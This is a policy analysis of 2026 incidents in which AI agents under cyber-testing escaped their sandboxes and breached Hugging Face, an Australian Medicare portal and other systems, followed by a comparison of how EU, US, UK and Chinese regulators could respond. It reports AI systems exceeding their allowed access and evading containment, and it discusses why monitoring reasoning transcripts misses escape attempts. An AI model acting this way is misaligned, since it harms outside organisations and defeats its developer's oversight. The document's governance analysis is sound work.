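On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack in an environment with restricted internet access. DW reports that, according to OpenAI, the models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then targeted Hugging Face for help with the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

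Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, uses technical details presented at a security conference in early August to describe a collective of model instances that shared what they had found, so the phrase "rogue agent", in the singular, may be misleading. The intrusion may also have spread to platforms other than Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) counts four, though an AI wrote that summary.

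The intrusion meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, since nobody had told the models to attack another company. Whether it meets the second half is less clear. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI could presumably have shut the models down at any point, but only if it had known what they were doing. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though that is no reassurance about its containment of the models.

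### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* refers to several Claude models, while a later Euronews report refers to one.

Two leading developers had now failed in the same way within weeks, both while testing their models' hacking skills. Such tests combine a capable attacker with an instruction to attack, so one would expect containment to fail there first. The Code of Practice encourages these tests, because a company can't assess the risk of cyber-attacks without finding out whether its model can carry them out.

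### What the companies told the Commission

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. The officials expected more information and left open whether they would follow up formally. According to a headline that Euractiv links to, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The Act may not have required this, since a company can file a report as a precaution.

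It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported on time, because the Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI recognised its own models on the day of Hugging Face's announcement, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day the company made its public admission. If it had known since the weekend of the attack, the deadline was earlier.

The Commission could not compel anything until 2 August. It sent its first general requests to AI companies later that month, but still relied initially on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hand over. The AI Office then judged these voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny and Constantin both summarise the Euronews article, but neither mentions what was missing. The Office's later questions suggest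 that it lacked a full list of escapes and a clear account of their effects in Europe.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests. She also thought hard competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough.

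The finding that the voluntary documents were insufficient has limited legal effect, because the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after receiving inadequate answers to a formal request. The Office may have learned a good deal from the ten weeks of informal exchange after 2 August, but the exchange brought it no closer to such an evaluation.

### The panel's meeting and the November questions

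According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October discussed the incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which models help build more capable successors. Virkkunen told the panel that the Office's requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

Bot Mutiny, citing the Euronews article, reports the experts' warning that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. The experts also said that many incidents might be going unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. On the same day, Virkkunen called Europe's rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Both could be right, because companies can neglect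 the duties that an adequate law imposes. But a law that depends on companies' reports will not work well if the experts are right about unreported incidents.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

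The question about every breach is probably the most useful, because a company has to disclose an intrusion the victim has already announced but can keep quiet about an agent that escaped and did no visible damage. Other cases had surfaced by then, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal and an attack by OpenAI's models on a German website. Since a misleading answer can lead to a fine, the companies had to decide carefully what counts as breaching containment.

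### The testing exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption protects ordinary research. Laboratories build many experimental models that never reach a customer, and lawmakers did not want to require compliance documents for each one. The exception to the exemption covers trials on real people or in real workplaces, where outsiders bear some of the risk. When lawmakers wrote these two provisions, they did not have in mind an agent that starts a test in a sealed environment and finishes it on someone else's servers.

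### The case that the Act does not apply

The AI Act's wording favours the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models and Article 2(8) exempts testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped.

The exception for real-world testing doesn't easily fit either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the open internet, so it would be odd to call their escape a real-world test.

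Küsters concludes that the incident, which he considers the most consequential AI security incident to date, probably falls outside the Act's reporting regime. If so, the Commission learned of it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The intrusion could still be illegal under other laws, since Article 2(8) leaves the rest of EU law in force.

### The case that it does

The agent ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released in Europe. The exemption covers testing only before a model goes on the market, so it arguably would not protect a test of that model.

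This argument is strong but depends on facts that are not public. MLex (2026) described the models as unreleased, and the American administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release only on 8 July, about a week before Hugging Face's announcement. The Commission would have to establish the dates of the European release and of the test. OpenAI might also object that the version tested differed from the one on sale. That objection looks weak, because under the Commission's guidelines, versions that a provider develops from the same main training run count as one model.

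Another argument is that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A provider that sells a model could therefore have broken the law by running careless tests during development, before the sale. But on this reading, Article 55 seems to cover activity that Article 2(8) excludes. A court could reconcile the two by holding that the duty begins when the model goes on the market but extends back to everything the provider should have assessed by then.

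The broadest argument is that the research exemption stops applying once an agent escapes containment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not leave "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This makes sense as policy, because research is exempt on the basis that it stays in the laboratory. But the Act's duties apply when a model is placed on the market, and an agent's break-in at a company does not amount to placing it on the market.

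### The Commission's position

The Commission has put forward more than one theory of how the Act applies to the incidents. In September it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. In October an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Stanciuc reported in December that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

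The December theory is the safest for the Commission, at least against OpenAI, because the Act states the duty it relies on, and OpenAI sells systemic-risk models in Europe. The official's test is harder to defend because it makes the law depend on where the damage falls, which the company doesn't choose. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion also affected customers in the EU. If Anthropic's model happened to break into three organisations with no connection to Europe, that test would put the same kind of failure outside the Act.

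Euronews reported that the Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The comparison shows a gap in the Commission's position, because EU rules on genetically modified microorganisms make laboratories assess the risk, choose suitable containment and notify the authorities before certain work begins. If the AI Office doesn't enforce during testing, it can't insist on proper containment until an agent has escaped.

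Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers escapes. He is right about the uncertainty, because a company planning a dangerous test this winter can't tell whether it must send the AI Office a risk assessment beforehand or a report if something goes wrong.

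### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company trains a powerful model and never sells it. Its staff use it as an agent to write software, run experiments and help design the next model. This could be the company's most dangerous model, because it works on the company's own systems and may have fewer restrictions than a commercial product.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover this model, because the company has not offered it to anyone and so has not placed it on the market. The company hardly needs the testing exemption, which would fit badly anyway because the agent is already in regular use, writing the company's software every day.

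The text of the Act gives some support to the Commission's suggestion that internal use may count as placing a model on the market. An agent is an AI system, and a company puts a system into service when it first uses it for its own purposes in the EU. Recital 97 says that when a model's provider puts a system containing that model into service, the model counts as placed on the market. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A recital guides interpretation but can't create a duty by itself.

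Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends largely on what the model does. If it only summarises meetings, the exclusion applies. If it writes the code behind the company's chatbot, the Commission could call it essential to a service. If it escapes and copies the personal data of a European firm's customers, it has affected people's rights, which may be a firmer basis for the Commission's position than an "impact on the EU market".

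| What happens to the internal model | Narrow reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test it on an isolated network | Not covered | Not covered |
| Staff use it to write code for the company's products | Probably not covered | Possibly covered, if the products depend on it |
| It escapes and breaks into a European firm | Not covered | Covered |
| It escapes and breaks into firms with no link to the EU | Not covered | Probably not covered |

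The argument in the second row also depends on where the agent is used. Putting a system into service means using it in the EU, so the argument works for a company whose engineers use the agent in Dublin, but not if everyone who uses it is in California.

On either reading, the AI Office may not know that the model exists. A company that believes the Act doesn't cover its model will not notify the Commission, and the first sign could be an intrusion somewhere else. The Office can get some information indirectly, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in Europe and must answer questions about them. It can ask how they protect the weights of their commercial models from agents running on the same internal network, but it would have to tie each question to a model that the Act covers.

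Lawmakers could close much of the gap by applying the safety duties from the day a model crosses the compute threshold, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Lagodinsky's remark that the risk begins with "technological availability" rather than public release supports this approach. The EU would still need a legal basis for regulating a model that stays in the United States. It could require a company to contain all its frontier models soundly before selling any of them in Europe, though the US government would probably object.

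### Speed

The agent that attacked Hugging Face did its work in a weekend. The Commission's response took much longer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its own incidents | 9 |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | 12 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds its special meeting | 80 |
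| 12 October | News reports confirm that both companies have received binding requests | 83 |
| 25 November | Both companies have answered two requests each | 127 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may be near | 136 |

This is slow for frontier AI, though not compared with the platform cases, in which a fine took about two years. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while the Commission was still collecting answers about models from July.

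The Commission lacked its powers for only 12 of the 136 days. Staff shortages probably explain some of the rest. But a formal request requires neither an evaluation nor proof of a breach, so the Office could have sent one in the first week of August, asking for a list of all escapes and their effects in Europe, while continuing its informal talks.

None of the Commission's tools could have stopped the intrusion while it was happening. Stopping an intrusion in progress depends on the developer noticing it. The Commission can make the next escape less likely, and how quickly it follows up matters because companies keep running similar tests in the meantime.

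### Reach

The EU says the Act is powerful enough because it threatens companies with massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But a ban has little effect on a model still in testing, because there is nothing to withdraw from the European market. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Scannell was wrong to tell MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models at all and that fines are its strongest power. For an unreleased model, though, the practical result is close to what he describes.

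EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not exist when the company acted, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August. To fine either company, the Commission would probably have to show a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that the company left uncorrected. The attack on the German website, which came to light around the beginning of September, could be easier to penalise if it happened in August or later.

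### Evidence

Hugging Face supplied much of the independent evidence. It detected the intrusion itself, reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agent's activity, and then published an in-depth report. In late July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted that report with OpenAI's seven bullet points. More technical detail followed in August. But Hugging Face's records cover only what happened on its own systems, so they can't show how the models left the test environment, whether a warning went off inside OpenAI, or whether the models had tried before.

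Only the developer has that evidence, and it may not have looked at all of it. Küsters argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one transcript is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks, and ten of them contain an escape attempt. Its monitor catches all ten but also flags one harmless task in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,010 alerts, of which the share that matters is:

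10 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%

A company in this position can answer the Commission's question about breaches honestly and still leave some out. The Office could request a sample of the raw records and search it with its own tools, which would also test whether newer models are harder to monitor. This would require more technical staff than reading written answers does.

### Where the cases stood in December

In early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies. It had not found a breach or published its interpretation of Article 2(8). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

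Opening proceedings would make the legal dispute harder to avoid but would not settle it. Before imposing any fine, the Commission would have to issue preliminary findings explaining why the testing exemption did not apply. If the company challenged the fine, the EU courts' judgment would bind the Commission in the next case.

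## How do national governments' tools compare?

A government with a frontier developer on its territory can act faster and more forcefully than the Commission because it has police, courts and intelligence agencies there. But few governments supervise developers as routinely as the AI Act requires. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. The British government tested models only by agreement with the companies, and China required approval before a public launch but used this power mainly to control political content.

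### What only the host state can do

Suppose an AI agent at a company in San Francisco starts breaking into other firms' servers one evening, and the managers on duty insist that nothing is wrong. The FBI can ask a judge for a search warrant that night, enter the building and copy the logs before anyone alters them. A court can order the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines. The European Commission could send the company a request for information, and the company would have until the deadline to answer.

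Some government powers depend on where the computers are. If an AI agent has copied itself to a server in Frankfurt, German police can seize that server, but the FBI would need their help. EU member states therefore have some of these powers even though very few frontier developers have their headquarters there.

Legislators wrote computer crime laws with human offenders in mind. The American statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and British and Australian laws are similar. After the July intrusion, even the head of Hugging Face believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Police can still investigate such a case, since they don't know at the start who is responsible, but prosecutors would struggle to convict a company whose agent acted against its wishes.

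Governments also have classified knowledge that helps with testing. In 2024 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, began checking whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A private tester can't easily write good questions on this subject because the answers are classified. The AI Office has no nuclear secrets. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, could help it but isn't required to.

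Emergency powers are the quickest tool. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, their safety test results and how they protect model weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 his administration used export law, which also governs sales of AI chips, against Anthropic's models. A president can start and stop using such powers within weeks. The Commission acts more slowly, but it can't repeal the AI Act by itself.

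### Military and national-security uses

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If an army and a bank buy the same system, the Act still covers the bank's use.

The exclusion for military use mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. If a European defence ministry built a hacking agent on a commercial model and the agent spread to civilian networks, the AI Office could question the model's provider but would have no authority over the agent. The government that launched the agent would probably also investigate it. Under Article 346 of the EU's founding treaty, that government could also withhold information if it considered disclosure harmful to its essential security interests.

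The Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about the mass retention of phone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law just by citing national security. That ruling would help if a ministry tried to shield an ordinary commercial product, but not if it were shielding a genuine weapon.

California's frontier AI law has a similar gap. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it exempts lawful activity of the federal government. Military agents may be among the most dangerous if they escape, since their builders want them to be good at breaking into computers. In both Europe and the United States, only the government that uses these agents supervises them.

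### The United States: no federal law yet

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, is the federal body that tests frontier models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release, but it can't compel them to. The administration's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI in June relied on export law and a request, not on any statute about AI safety.

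Members of Congress have proposed several replacements for this arrangement. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

By September, senators were discussing stronger measures. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

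Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on 24 September. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

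That penalty is small for a frontier developer but keeps growing. A company with $50 billion of yearly revenue takes in $250,000 in under three minutes. A single violation would have to last for this long to match the AI Act's maximum fine of $1.5 billion for the same company:

$1.5 billion ÷ $250,000 = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years

If the board found a hundred violations at once, the daily penalties would reach that amount in 60 days. The daily penalty would also give the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, which a single European fine does not.

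Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Its threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it would in effect make the Department of Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The Next Web reported that the government would first have to show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

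A court hearing would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But the July intrusion killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so to block a model after a similar incident, officials would have to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

None of these proposals was law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

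### California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have gone further. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

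California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and its fullest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish a report with each new model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

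California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that never leave the company. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill's digest on the news site CalMatters. The state keeps these summaries confidential. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to argue about whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

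Incident reporting is much weaker. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The final text counts loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice has no such condition for a serious cybersecurity breach.

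Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released new models without publishing them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the state could penalise OpenAI without proving that the models were dangerous. However, a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less in its framework.

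After the July incident, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another that requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. He then ordered state agencies to write new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill that he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, and much of this depends on his successor.

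New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In July 2026 Illinois added a yearly independent audit of large AI companies, which neither of the other two state laws requires (ABC7 Chicago 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*).

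### California's lawsuit

California's strongest response to the July intrusion was a lawsuit that did not use its AI law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which don't require him to show that OpenAI meant to attack anyone.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had reportedly acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September.

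Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. A spokesperson pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. But if the complaint's figures are correct, those reports covered only about a third of the incidents.

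The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities in the case. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

But California's courts can instead count each misleading statement as a violation, and a large company can make many. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests models.

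That order could matter more than the money. A judge who required sealed test environments and outside monitoring would be regulating development directly, which the Commission says it won't do during the testing phase. Getting such an order may take a long time. Californian counties and cities began a public nuisance case against lead paint makers in 2000 and settled it in 2019. A judge can order temporary measures much earlier, but only if the state shows that it is likely to win or that waiting would do more harm.

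### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to provide their models, but companies have given it unusually deep access. In July, for example, it tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards meant to prevent the model's use for hacking.

Testers can get access to a model faster by agreement than by compulsion because nobody has to establish legal grounds first. A company may also be more open with testers who can't fine it. But the company decides which model to share, when, and for how long. If the testers find something alarming just before a launch, they can advise the company to wait but can't require it to.

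Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models when it took office in 2024, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Existing British laws are powerful but cover different problems. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue for failing to deal with illegal content, but that power has little bearing on an AI agent that escapes from a test environment.

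The UK is also partly a host state. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so British courts and police can reach many of its staff. The British government depends much more on goodwill when dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main operations are in California.

### China: approval before public launch

China's rules come closest to a licensing system. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. In practice the company has to wait for approval, and officials may test the model themselves. Just over 300 services had completed registration by the end of 2024.

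A Chinese technical document from February 2024 sets a pass mark for companies' AI models. A tester puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

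This shows that a state can set a numerical standard and apply it to hundreds of products. But the standard allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be acceptable for unwanted text, which officials can delete afterwards, but nobody would accept an agent that tried to escape in 100 runs out of 1,000. Testing answers to questions also reveals little about what an agent does with tools and an internet connection.

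The measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during an internal test, and the AI Act may not either. Other Chinese laws could still apply. Since November 2025, for instance, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control but isn't binding.

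*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) counted how often official documents from 2017 to 2024 mentioned different kinds of regulation. Binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of the Chinese mentions, the largest share. The count measures emphasis and can't show how strictly officials enforce the rules or whether the rules deal with the most dangerous models. Chinese companies do have good reason to comply, since the regulator can suspend a service and they have little prospect of defeating it in court.

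### The four regimes side by side

| | EU | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Compulsory requests; incident reports | State reporting laws; subpoenas; mostly voluntary at federal level | By agreement | Registration documents; rapid reports of cyber incidents |
| Evaluation | Compulsory access, with no announced use so far | By agreement with CAISI | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Company's own assessment, plus official tests |
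| Licensing | None | No AI licence, but officials have used export licensing | None | Approval before public launch |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | State penalties and lawsuits; federal emergency powers | General law only | Suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
| Reach | Models on the EU market | Companies and data centres in the country; exports | Staff and computers in the UK; otherwise goodwill | Services for the public in mainland China |

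### Australia: a victim without a regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia has no frontier developer of its own where it could send police, and it had no law requiring OpenAI to report a loss of control. In December 2025 the government had set aside a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chosen to rely on existing law and a new AI safety institute. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but the duty falls on whoever holds the data. In this case the government's side held the data and didn't know about the breach.

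Laws outside Australia were little help to its regulators. California's law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. If OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, the AI Act allowed the Commission to share confidential information with Australian regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement, and did not require it to do so.

Information Age reported that by November Australia was planning tougher AI rules. The most useful rule would probably require a company to tell the government within a few days of learning that its agent has entered an Australian system. OpenAI sells its products in Australia, so it has business to lose there. A foreign developer with no Australian business could ignore the rule, and a developer that hadn't noticed what its agent had done wouldn't report it.

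The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose leading authors come from Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, examined 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study excludes military AI and relies on published rules, so it may miss arrangements that governments keep secret.

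### Would a host state act against its own companies?

The case for relying on host states is that their tools work when speed matters. The Commerce Department's June order took two leading models offline, and the Commission has never done anything comparable. Host states also have a strong reason of their own to act, because if an AI agent attacks a power grid, the developer's neighbours may well be among the first victims.

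California also acted against its best-known AI company. It subpoenaed OpenAI 71 days after the company's admission, slightly before the first news reports confirming the Commission's binding requests. California went to court 118 days after the admission, while the Commission was still waiting for answers.

Still, a host state has reasons to regulate lightly. Frontier developers bring it tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, and many of the people a careless developer endangers live and vote elsewhere. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of opposing a stricter state AI bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The successor bill lost most of its maximum penalty and much of its incident reporting before he signed it.

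National loyalty can also affect what a government chooses to test. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be right, and it is useful to DeepSeek's customers. CAISI needed no permission to test DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download their weights, but it needs an American company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

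The Department of Commerce, which would house the Schatz-Warner safety board, also promotes American exports. The AI Office has a similar conflict of interest because it promotes European AI, but few of the companies it supervises most closely are European. It is more likely to be too strict than too lenient, since a regulator may give too little weight to what a ban would cost a company that its own voters don't own or work for.

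The host state's tools probably outweigh its bias in a visible emergency, when its officials feel threatened. The bias matters more in ordinary times, when officials have to read reports, ask for more tests and irritate a successful company over a risk that may never materialise. That work suits a regulator with less stake in the company's success. Washington also issued the June orders to one company at a time, without publishing its grounds, so they are poor evidence that it would act as firmly against a company it favoured.

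### Does overlap add scrutiny or only cost?

From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours, under the EU's Code within five days, and to California within 15 days, and each defines a reportable incident differently. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would add a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

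The largest developers can easily afford to comply with several regimes. If five regimes each cost a company $20 million a year, the total would be 0.2 per cent of $50 billion in revenue. The time of a few specialists is scarcer. The engineers who can explain how an agent escaped are also the ones who need to prevent another escape, and they can't do that while answering five sets of questions from regulators.

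How much safety the extra regulators add depends on whether they look at different evidence. Suppose each of three regulators has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If all three read the same company report, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may stay close to 30 per cent. Three copies of one safety framework therefore mostly add work. A subpoena in California, a hands-on test in London and raw logs in Brussels would together be much more useful.

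The Commission, for example, asked OpenAI about every instance in which a model had breached containment, and had the answers by 25 November. Nine days earlier, California had published a figure of more than 80 incidents in its complaint. Commission officials can now compare the two counts, which neither regulator could have done alone. If the numbers differ, the reason might be innocent, such as a different definition of losing control, but OpenAI would have to explain it.

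Companies would prefer one set of rules, and several proposals in Congress would override state laws to provide it. The AI Act similarly limited what member states could add, but it replaced national rules with binding EU duties. If a House draft suspended state laws on AI development for three years without equally strong federal duties, it would remove scrutiny along with compliance costs. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) and dozens of other signatories asked the Senate in September to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it.

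That would leave some duplication. Congress could reduce it by creating a single form and deadline for incident reports, which every state could read, while leaving each state free to investigate and sue. The California case suggests that the freedom to sue is the part worth protecting, since the state's own AI law did not even require a report of the attack.

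## What can standards bodies do that regulators cannot?

Standards bodies can give companies in many countries the same detailed technical instructions without waiting for a treaty or a new law. That would help a developer that may soon have to report a single agent's escape to regulators in the EU, California and New York in three different formats. But standards bodies can't inspect or fine companies, and no harmonised standard yet covers frontier models.

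### How a standard gets legal force

The Commission starts the process by asking two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular articles of a law. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. CENELEC handles electrical technology and CEN most other fields, so they share a committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. The Commission sent its first AI request in 2023.

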